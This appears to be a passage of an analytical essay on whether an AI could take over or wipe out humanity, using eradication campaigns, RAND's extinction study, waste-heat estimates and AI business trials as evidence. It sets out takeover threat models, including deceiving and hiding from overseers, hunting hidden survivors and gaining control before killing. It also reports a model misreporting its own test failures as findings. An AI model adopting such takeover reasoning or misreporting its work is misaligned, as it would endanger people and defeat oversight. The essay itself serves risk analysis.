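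In this example, a population ten times as large would take only one more sweep, so large numbers give little protection. Differences between the animals protect them much more, because the survivors of a real campaign are often the ones that avoid traps, dislike the bait or live on cliffs. If one rabbit in 1,000 lives where the hunters never look, 100 rabbits will survive every sweep until the hunters find out where else to look.

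Costs in real campaigns have risen in much the same way. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago Island in four and a half years for $6.1 million. Most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove, but the final ones cost more than $10,000 each. The last 1,000, just over 1% of the goats, took a year and a half and $2 million, about a third of the money. *Factors and costs associated with removal of a newly established population* (Fischer, Snow and colleagues, 2020) reports that officials in Illinois removed 376 wild pigs from one county. The first 99% cost an average of $50 each, and the last 1%, about four pigs, cost 84 times as much per pig.

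After the last animal in an eradication campaign dies, people still have to confirm that none are left. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, describes the search for surviving rabbits on Macquarie Island, which covers 12,785 hectares. A virus and poisoned bait had killed nearly all of an estimated 150,000 rabbits. The planners thought that more than 100 might survive, but the teams on the island found and killed only 13, the last of them in November 2011. They also found signs of at least three others, which they never located and assumed had died. People with dogs kept searching until March 2014 and covered more than 92,000 kilometres, most of that time after the last rabbit had died.

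A lone survivor can be hard to catch. Researchers released a single rat on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares and needed 18 weeks to catch it. By then it had swum 400 metres across open water to another island.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization ran the final campaign from 1966 to 1977, and at first its plan required little knowledge of where the disease was. Each country was to vaccinate at least 80% of its people, in the hope that the virus would run out of people to infect.

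Mass vaccination against smallpox worked in some countries and failed in others. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of 23 million people, but the region still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the 5% they had missed (Cohen, 2019, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*). That 5% was more than a million people, and if they mixed mainly with each other, the virus could keep spreading among them. Elsewhere, vaccinators kept their totals high by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to reach.

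WHO's experts first raised the smallpox vaccination target to 100%. The campaign then switched to surveillance and containment, in which workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. William Foege, an epidemiologist who helped design this strategy, admits in *Confronting emerging infections* (1998) that nobody knew how to eradicate smallpox when the campaign began. The programme in West and Central Africa changed strategy a year and a half after it started and still reached zero cases on time and under budget.

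Finding smallpox cases took a great deal of local information. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, describes how workers got it in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). In Indonesia, a worker would visit a school and show pupils a picture of a child with the smallpox rash, and they would say which houses had the disease. In India, reports of cases went up through a hierarchy of offices, which delayed and sometimes changed them. So the campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in repeated ten-day sweeps. They found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first of these searches.

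Towards the end, each remaining smallpox case took more effort to find, as the last goats had. One worker in Ethiopia walked for 15 days to check two reported cases, and both turned out to be chickenpox. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977.

Local knowledge doesn't explain all of this success. Henderson thought a vaccine that could withstand tropical heat was even more critical than case-finding, and four East African countries used it to eliminate smallpox before they had set up a system for finding cases. Smallpox was also unusually easy to find, because nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash. The vaccine made detailed knowledge unnecessary in some countries, but the campaign could not have eradicated smallpox everywhere without searching for cases.

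### Malaria

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which WHO launched in 1955, followed a standard plan in which crews sprayed the inside walls of houses with insecticide, mainly DDT, to kill the mosquitoes that rested there. According to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011), the planners assumed that they already had all the knowledge they needed. They abandoned older measures such as draining marshes. They also wanted to prevent any local departure from the plan, so they preferred to train new staff, since experienced malaria specialists tended to adapt it to local conditions. Henderson later complained that the planners had designed a military operation to be carried out "in an identical manner whatever the battlefield".

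Spraying eliminated malaria from many places. *The Global Health System*, an article on the lessons of malaria policy, reports considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or fairly rich. The same approach failed where conditions were different. Some mosquitoes in Greece were resistant to DDT by 1951, and mosquitoes in southern Mexico avoided sprayed walls. Nobody had a workable plan for tropical Africa, which had much of the world's malaria.

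No one had a clear idea of how to detect the last malaria cases, either. WHO's experts suggested that crews stop spraying an area once cases had fallen below a certain rate, but also advised managers to use local judgement. The managers relied on the rate alone. In Sri Lanka, long considered a model, the surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and a major epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. WHO's member states gave up on quick worldwide eradication in 1969. The effort had cost more than $2.5 billion by 1975.

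Comparing the two diseases can't show clearly how much local knowledge matters, because the malaria campaign had no vaccine, many people carry malaria without symptoms, and the United States stopped paying into WHO's special malaria fund in 1963. But Nájera and colleagues make a good case that the rigid plan itself did harm. Their account also fits Hayek's distinction between scientific knowledge and knowledge of particular circumstances. The planners knew how malaria spread but not how mosquitoes behaved in each region, and they discouraged the people who did know.

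### Rats and mice on South Georgia

A uniform plan can still eradicate a species from an area if it covers everywhere the species might live. Ships had accidentally brought rats and mice to South Georgia, a mountainous British island of about 3,500 square kilometres in the South Atlantic. *Rodent eradication scaled up* (Martin and Richardson, 2017) describes how a small charity set out to kill all of them. In 2011, 2013 and 2015, its helicopters dropped poisoned bait on every part of the island where rodents might live. The project cleared more than 100,000 hectares and cost £10 million, according to *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, a page from the island's government (GSGSSI).

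The team used force in place of information, like the controller that pushes every switch on the board, so it did not have to know where any particular rat was. It did need general knowledge about rats, such as what they would eat and how high in the mountains they lived. It also knew that rats could not cross the glaciers that ran down to the sea. The glaciers divided the rodents into separate populations, so the team could clear one part of the island, check that the method worked and come back two years later to clear more of it.

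Sparing the island's other animals took further planning. Martin and Richardson report that 13 of the 21 radio-tagged ducks they relocated died, though the bird populations seem to have recovered within a few years. The team spread the work over several seasons, partly to avoid putting all the birds at risk at once. An attacker who didn't care what else died could skip these precautions.

The first phase of baiting took 28 days, but checking the results of the whole operation took six months. A team searched the island more than two years after the last bait drop, using three trained dogs and over 4,600 detection devices. It found no sign of rodents, and the island was officially declared free of them in May 2018.

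Blanket coverage doesn't always work. A similar operation against rats on Henderson Island, in the Pacific, failed in 2011, and investigators couldn't attribute the failure to any mistake in how the team carried it out.

Animals can also return to a cleared island from outside. After the first phase on South Georgia, the tracks of a single rat appeared in the snow near the main base. The rat had probably come from one of two ships that had docked there in the previous few days. In the Galápagos, people have put goats back on cleared islands at least nine times, sometimes to pressure the national park in a dispute over fishing. Removing people from the whole planet would be different, because nobody would be left elsewhere to return.

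### China's war on sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Farmers had complained that sparrows ate their grain. Millions of people destroyed nests, killed chicks and banged pots to keep the adult birds from resting. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years, according to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the species almost disappeared from China. Some sparrows took refuge at the Polish embassy in Beijing, which refused to let anyone in to drive them out. A crowd drummed around the embassy for two days, and the staff then had to shovel away the dead birds.

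The killing took enormous labour but hardly any knowledge. Foreseeing the consequences was much harder. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but insects can make up 70–80% of what their chicks eat, and many of those insects eat crops. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao Zedong about this before the campaign, pointing out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744 and had to bring in new ones after insects multiplied. Mao went ahead anyway. Insects spread widely in 1959, and in the spring of 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests. It then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

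Zhu could predict that harvests would suffer, but not by how much. Frank and colleagues estimated the loss more than sixty years later, using newly digitized farm records. They had no good counts of sparrows from before the campaign, so they used ecological models to work out how well each county suited the birds. Before 1958, this suitability had no relation to harvests. Afterwards, for each standard deviation of extra suitability (roughly a typical difference between counties), rice yields fell by an additional 5.3% and wheat yields by an additional 8.7%.

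From this they calculate that the loss of the sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and nearly two million of the famine's 16.5 to 45 million deaths. These national figures are less certain than the comparison between counties because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had killed sparrows.

The state worsened the famine by taking more grain from the counties that suited sparrows best, apparently because it expected them to gain most from the campaign. Farmers limited the damage by growing more sweet potatoes, which grow underground and so suffer less from insects, and which the state did not collect.

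The sparrow campaign supports one half of premise 2, that destroying something takes far less knowledge than running it. It also illustrates the risk of destroying something you depend on. An AI that needed nothing from people could ignore the consequences of removing them, but one that still relied on them could make Mao's mistake.

### Extinctions that nobody intended

People have wiped out many species without trying to. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects historical comparisons for the risk from advanced AI, including an estimate that half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. The climate was also changing, so humans may not have caused all of these extinctions. Hunters had to know a lot about the animals they killed, but they did not have to count them, track down the last ones or even realize that the species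 was disappearing.

Sailors accidentally brought rats to South Georgia, and over two centuries the rats destroyed most of the island's birds. Removing the rats cost £10 million.

Habitat loss is now one of the main causes of extinction, and causing it requires the least knowledge. People who clear a forest for farmland don't need to know which species live there. They also don't need an expensive search for the last survivors, because animals that escape the clearance may have nowhere left to feed or breed. Continued farming then keeps the forest species out without any monitoring.

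Hunting, disease and habitat loss work differently, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that an AI might cause harm in yet another way. But Freitas-Groff sees a common pattern, in which one species spreads and uses whatever it finds, regardless of how this affects the others living there. An AI that took over land and energy for its own purposes could fit that pattern. It would then need far less information about people than the smallpox campaign needed about smallpox.

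Wiping out humans by destroying their habitat would take a great deal of force rather than knowledge. Humans needed thousands of years and the labour of billions of people to change as much land as they have. Habitat loss also mainly kills off species with narrow needs, while rats and sparrows do well in cities and on farms. People, like rats, can live in almost any climate and eat many kinds of food.

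### How people differ from rats and smallpox

The team on South Georgia could clear part of the island, wait two years and use the same method elsewhere, because the remaining rats could not learn what had happened. People would hear about an attack within hours and start preparing. An attacker would therefore have to strike almost everywhere at once, which takes more coordination. The attacker would also need more confidence in the plan, without the trial run that made the island campaign much safer to attempt.

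People also hide, sometimes even from those who want to help them. An epidemiologist who took part in the smallpox campaign in Bangladesh, quoted by Cohen, recalls that vaccinators pulled women and children out from under beds, chased those who ran and broke down locked doors. People who knew that someone wanted to kill them would try much harder to hide. Unlike the rats on South Georgia, they could also fight back by attacking the machines hunting them or the machines' power supply.

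The smallpox campaign could finish by searching for the remaining cases because so many people wanted it to succeed. Children told health workers which houses had the disease, and India paid 100 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak. An AI hunting for people would get less help, although the informers and bounty hunters in the occupied Netherlands show that it might get some. It could also use people's need for company to find them. Hunters in the Galápagos released goats with radio collars and followed them to thousands of others.

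In other ways, people are more vulnerable than the animals in these campaigns. A few rats can start a new population within months, whereas a child takes well over a decade to grow old enough to have children. Most people depend on others for food, water, power and medicine, so an attacker who cut off these supplies could kill many of them without finding each one. The Chinese famine killed tens of millions of people in three years, though the government wasn't trying to kill them.

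Even so, most people survived the famine. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, it killed 18% of the population, by one estimate that Frank and colleagues cite. A worldwide loss of supplies could be far worse, since no region would be left to send help. But the people most likely to survive would be those who already grow, catch or gather their own food, and many of them live in remote places, where a search would be most expensive.

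## How well AI systems run things today

Wrecking a society may take little knowledge, but that would matter less if AI made running one easy. An AI could then dominate the world by governing it, and premise 1, that no single agent can hold the knowledge needed to run a society, would be false.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model of how AI could move control from people on the spot to a central authority. It has three parties, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Each can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They first settle who owns the cafés, then choose how much effort to make, and finally divide the earnings.

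The division follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party what it would add on average if the parties joined the business one at a time in random order. Because the managers can only work together through head office, a manager's reward depends half on what that manager could earn alone, one sixth on what the manager could earn with head office, and one third on what all three could earn together.

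Suppose some extra effort by a manager would add $6 if the manager and head office used only that manager's café. Suppose also that a manager who owned the café could get a share α of this $6 alone. The manager's reward for the effort would then be $1 from working with head office and $3α from working alone. If head office owned both cafés, the manager could earn nothing alone, but head office could coordinate the cafés and multiply the value of the effort by λ. The manager would then get $λ. The reward from all three working together is the same either way, so managers have more reason to make the effort under central ownership if

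λ > 1 + 3α

Head office also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so centralization is more efficient whenever this condition holds. For example, if managers could get half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply the value by more than 2.5 to meet the condition.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by assuming that a café is worth nothing without its manager's local knowledge. If managers can't hand this knowledge over, head office gains nothing by owning the cafés, and the managers should own them. AI can change this by turning the knowledge into recorded data, which head office can own, and the first calculation applies again. No human executive could consider everything known in even a medium-sized business, but AI lets head office process more data. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal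 to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from detailed sales records.

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with this, though the studies of concentration they cite don't yet cover AI as powerful as the kind they consider. The model also assumes that AI can record local knowledge, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a society's knowledge AI could record.

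### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Followers of Hayek can reply that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes Hayek's problem as one of discovery, because preferences, techniques and opportunities change while the economy is running. A café chain could have a perfect record of past sales and still not know how many people would pay $15 for a dish nobody has cooked before, and its customers may not know either until they see it on the menu.

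This is a good argument against collecting all the facts first and then computing a plan. It is weaker against a planner that learns by trial and error. Lange's planning board, for example, would have revised its prices whenever surpluses or shortages appeared. An AI could likewise put the new dish on the menu in ten cafés and see who bought it, but it would have to wait for the results, as Dean Ball points out about learning from any complex system. An AI could avoid some of this work by leaving markets in place, but then people would still be running much of society.

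Some existing knowledge is also hard to record because the person who has it doesn't realize it matters. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after deletion. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off, not a question of users' privacy, so the managers who might object don't hear about it. An AI that could read all the code might notice the problem without being told. It would have more trouble with knowledge that exists only in people's habits and experience, which Gogoll thinks can't be fully put into words.

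### A simulated planner against simulated markets

Fernández Salguero compared central planning with markets in a computer simulation in June 2026. Each simulated world has 150 economic sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner receives imperfect reports of what people want and calculates how much each sector must produce. The calculation uses Leontief's equation

x = Ax + d

where d is what people want to consume, x is total production, and A records how much of each product the sectors use up in making a unit of every other product. For example, if people want 100 units of electricity, and making each unit uses up 0.2 units of electricity, power plants must produce 125 units.

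In the simulated market, firms adjust their output as prices respond to shortages and surpluses. A second version, the "meta-market", adds stronger trading between places with different prices and more protection against risk. An evaluator then scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption. Lower scores are better.

The planner had the best score in every world. In the five worlds set aside for testing, it averaged 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market, where lower is better. When a simulated disruption hit fuel deliveries, the planner's score for unmet essential demand was 0.08 and the ordinary market's was 0.78. Fernández Salguero also ran five automated searches for conditions under which the planner would lose, and found none. Each search took only 18 steps through combinations of ten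 kinds of disruption, so it could easily have missed some.

However, Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. Unlike the market firms, the planner can use the table of what each sector needs. In a typical world, about 41% of sectors have no firm, which presumably leaves much of the demand for their products unmet. The simulation also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, and the worlds set aside for testing largely resemble the others. In a separate test, penalties made exaggerated reports unprofitable, but the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration.

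More seriously, the simulated economy never discovers a new product or a new way of making an old one. The amounts each sector needs are fixed, the same assumption that misled the Allied planners about ball bearings. The experiment shows that a computer can solve the planning equations, which Hayek could have accepted, but it doesn't test whether a planner could find out what numbers to put in them.

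### Shops, a café and websites

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has tested AI agents on real businesses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The startup signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news report that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

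In one case, Luna failed to use information it already had. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. When the lab finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, Luna recommended letting the worker go. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. One of the lab's founders thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

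An agent called Mona made a better start at a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an upbeat account after two weeks. Two weeks is too short to show that a café can cover its costs, especially when the novelty of an AI manager may attract customers. People can also exploit an AI manager. According to Slashdot, an earlier vending machine business went bankrupt after journalists manipulated the AI running it into giving away all the stock.

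In Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. The 15 businesses listed, run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have all lost money. Together they have made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. Santa Picked Up has made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs has made two sales and lost $503. None of these AIs had found an easy way to make money, but many businesses that people start also lose money at first, so without a human comparison these figures don't show that AIs are worse than people at starting and running a business.

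Newer models seem to do better at following a company's rules through a full workday. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to a model.

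*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI running a society could similarly mistake the effects of its own bad decisions for facts about the people it governed. Human rulers have made this mistake too, as when Ieng Thirith blamed enemy agents for the suffering in Cambodia.

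Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

AI is getting better at this work, though. In February, AI failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over to it. In Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, the researcher gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

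AI's ability to learn on the job may take longer to improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that AI struggled to get better at a complex board game through experience. Someone who runs a society has to keep learning from experience.

### From a shop to a society

These results are weak evidence about what a far stronger AI could do. Luna forgot a policy that was in its own records, so a better memory might have prevented the mistake. Hayek's problem is different because the facts a planner needs are scattered among other people or don't exist yet. Most of these trials also test one agent at a time, while a stronger AI could run many copies of itself.

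But even a perfect AI shopkeeper would not show that an AI could run an economy. Luna could look up what a candle cost because thousands of other people had bought and sold candles. It could also rely on landlords, suppliers and courts that it did not have to manage. An AI that replaced the whole economy would lose those prices and have to provide those services itself.

The trials also take place among people who mostly cooperate. The lab formally employed Luna's staff, guaranteed their pay, and stepped in when Luna failed. An AI that ruled people against their will would face false reports and sabotage, which better business skills might not prevent. On present evidence, premise 1 holds for today's systems, but it is unclear whether it would hold for a far stronger one.

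### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Computer security allows a closer comparison between breaking something and keeping it working, because people use AI for both. A flaw in a program is the same wherever people use that version. A safe repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything that relies on the program, and what relies on it varies between organizations. Suppose 10,000 organizations use the program, and a hurried repair has a 1% chance of causing a failure at each. One discovery then leads to 10,000 repairs and about 100 failures. The people who wrote the repair can't predict where the failures will happen unless they know how each organization has set up its systems.

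AI has made discoveries of software flaws more common, and organizations are hurrying to repair them before attackers can use them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes how this rush can itself cause failures. After AI helped find serious flaws in a widely used programming language, organizations received urgent calls to update their systems. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart as expected after these repairs, and blamed this for an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November.

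That outage was one of several within a week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States two days later. JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had problems. The government and the companies say there is no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft says AI did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.

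Rushed repairs may have contributed more to recent outages than public statements suggest. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show that repairs caused all of the outages. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the absence of an attacker as the frightening part.

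Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. This fits premise 2, that wrecking a society takes far less knowledge than running it, but only for small parts of a society. Knowing about a flaw isn't enough to stop anything from working, since an attacker must also reach a vulnerable system before someone repairs it. The November failures were also disruptions rather than collapses. The nationwide halt to flights, the longest in 25 years, lasted only a little over four hours.

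AI may well become as good at writing fixes for flaws as it is at finding them. It would still have to learn what depends on each system, but it could do much of that quickly if organizations gave it access to their networks. An AI trying to cause damage could use the same access to learn which systems matter most.

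## Could an AI remove humanity, and what would it still have to run?

An AI that broke much of the world's software would still leave about eight billion people alive. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether an AI could kill all of them. Their hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would have refuted, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

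### RAND's three scenarios

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how the team took nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people already fear, and worked out whether an AI could use each of them to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to. The study covers only the removal of humanity, so it excludes a catastrophe that ends civilization but leaves survivors.

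The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI set off every one.

They could not rule out extinction by disease. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard what was happening elsewhere, and the AI would still have to deal with each of them.

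Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But the team thought that deliberately heating the planet much further could make all of it uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". According to the study, it is also unclear what part AI would play. The hypothesis therefore held up less well than the team expected, though Vermeer still thinks it would be very hard for an AI to get rid of everyone.

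In any of these scenarios, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

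### Why collapse is easier than removal

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, today's economy would almost certainly collapse, but about 80 million people would survive, roughly the population of Germany. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 people, and thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To prevent that recovery, an AI would have to kill all but about one person in every three million.

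The survivors would tend to be the people hardest to reach, as with the last goats and rats in an eradication campaign. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause human extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. A society can collapse without any of these conditions being met.

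An AI might not have to find every survivor, though. The RAND team warns that people living after a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the species could die out even if enough people survived at first to sustain it.

RAND's four requirements also call for different kinds of knowledge. Controlling physical systems takes mostly technical knowledge. Persuading people and hiding from them take current knowledge of particular people, such as who guards a system, what they would believe and who might notice. Reaching isolated communities takes knowledge of where they are and how they live. Premise 2 is that wrecking a society takes far less knowledge than running it, and the study therefore fits this premise much better for the collapse of society than for the removal of humanity.

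### An AI that takes control first

In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three kinds of attack, all of which rely largely on technology that people already have or can foresee. A list of the gravest threats to humanity made in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, and one made in 2025 may have similar gaps.

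That is a fair criticism of the study's claim to cover what an AI could do, but it can't show that a fourth method exists. One commenter on the reply asked for a concrete example. Another defended the RAND team's decision to limit the study to techniques that could cause extinction.

The Observatory's other objection, which seems stronger to a reader of military history, is that people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to force the surrender. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could kill people later, by any means and over any length of time.

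The Dutch comparison makes taking control look too easy. Germany had already invaded with a large army, and the Netherlands had commanders who could surrender for the whole country, whereas nobody could surrender for all of humanity. Even the surrender didn't give the Germans control of every person, and thousands later went into hiding. But once an AI held power, it would control the physical systems on RAND's list and would no longer need to hide. It also might not need the first item on the list, the aim of causing extinction.

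### Dying as a by-product

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them as a side effect of using the world for something else, a point he also makes on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The AI could burn living things for energy, and if it surrounded the sun with machinery to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tell a story of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the story ends with the AI building more and more fusion plants until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, rather than with a coordinated attack.

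Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, and the planet gets warmer until it radiates that heat away. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) estimates that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, even if nobody burned any fossil fuel.

A rough formula shows how the warming builds up. If S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and W is the waste heat, the average surface temperature in kelvins is about

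T = 288 × (1 + W/S)^(1/4)

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy, so today's waste heat warms the planet very little. After nine doublings of energy use, the waste heat would warm it by about 6°C, after eleven by about 22°C, and after thirteen by about 69°C. At 1% growth a year, thirteen doublings take about 900 years. These estimates leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would increase the warming.

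An AI economy might grow much faster than today's. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Today's economy can't grow quickly by building more factories because it wouldn't have enough workers to staff them, but an automated economy could build its workers too. Binder found that its output could double about every year with American production methods from 2017, or about every two years if it avoided fossil fuels.

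At these rates, thirteen doublings of energy use would take 13 to 26 years. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a much more speculative paper, puts the limit at about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. These figures assume that nothing slows growth and that the energy comes from sources such as fusion. Binder does not predict thirteen doublings. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land that people and crops need.

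Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take enormous force but hardly any knowledge of its inhabitants. Waste heat from human industry has never come close to warming the planet enough to do this.

### How much it would cost to spare people

The main objection to this account is that an AI could keep people alive while giving up very little. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agrees that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive. But keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. This would reduce the resources they could eventually reach in space by well under a billionth, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive might be enough for them to do it.

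Soares doubts that an AI would have even this slight wish. He thinks that making an AI care slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A commenter on the essay finds this overconfident, because a mind that people created and trained could easily end up with a small preference for or against them.

A slight wish to spare humans might not always be enough. An AI in a hurry might care a great deal about a month's delay. If several AIs were racing for resources, one that held back could lose a large share to the others. Redwood Research also considers an AI that has the wish but never acts on it, much as human organizations rarely do a good job of tiny tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

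An AI might also keep people alive in a shelter while it destroyed the environment outside. This could count as removing humanity, because the definition used here includes leaving people with no means to act, but the AI would still have to run the shelter.

### What "by accident" assumes

Vermeer's statement that extinction could not happen by accident seems to contradict the idea that people could die as a by-product, but the two accounts differ in how much power the AI has. One of the RAND scenarios ends in much the same way, with a planet too hot to live on.

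In the RAND scenarios, people still run governments, factories and monitoring systems, so they would notice someone heating the planet and try to stop it. According to The Sociable, the study concludes that geoengineering on such a scale could not be unintentional, because whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers. An AI would hide it only if it had a purpose that people would oppose.

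In Soares's account, nobody can stop the AI, so it would have no need to deceive people, even if they watched the temperature rise and knew exactly what was causing it. Soares and the RAND study may therefore both be right, since the study considers an AI that has to act in a world people still control, and he describes an indifferent AI that already controls the world.

An AI with little power would have to know a lot about the people it deceived and the survivors it looked for. An AI with nearly all the power would need to know very little about people, but it would first have to get that power, and Dean Ball doubts that any AI could.

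### The people who keep an AI running

RAND's fourth requirement, that the AI keep operating without people, is the hardest to meet at present. The study concludes that if an AI killed a large part of the population, the infrastructure the AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At a minimum, machines would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new power stations. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they "would be taking themselves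 down with us".

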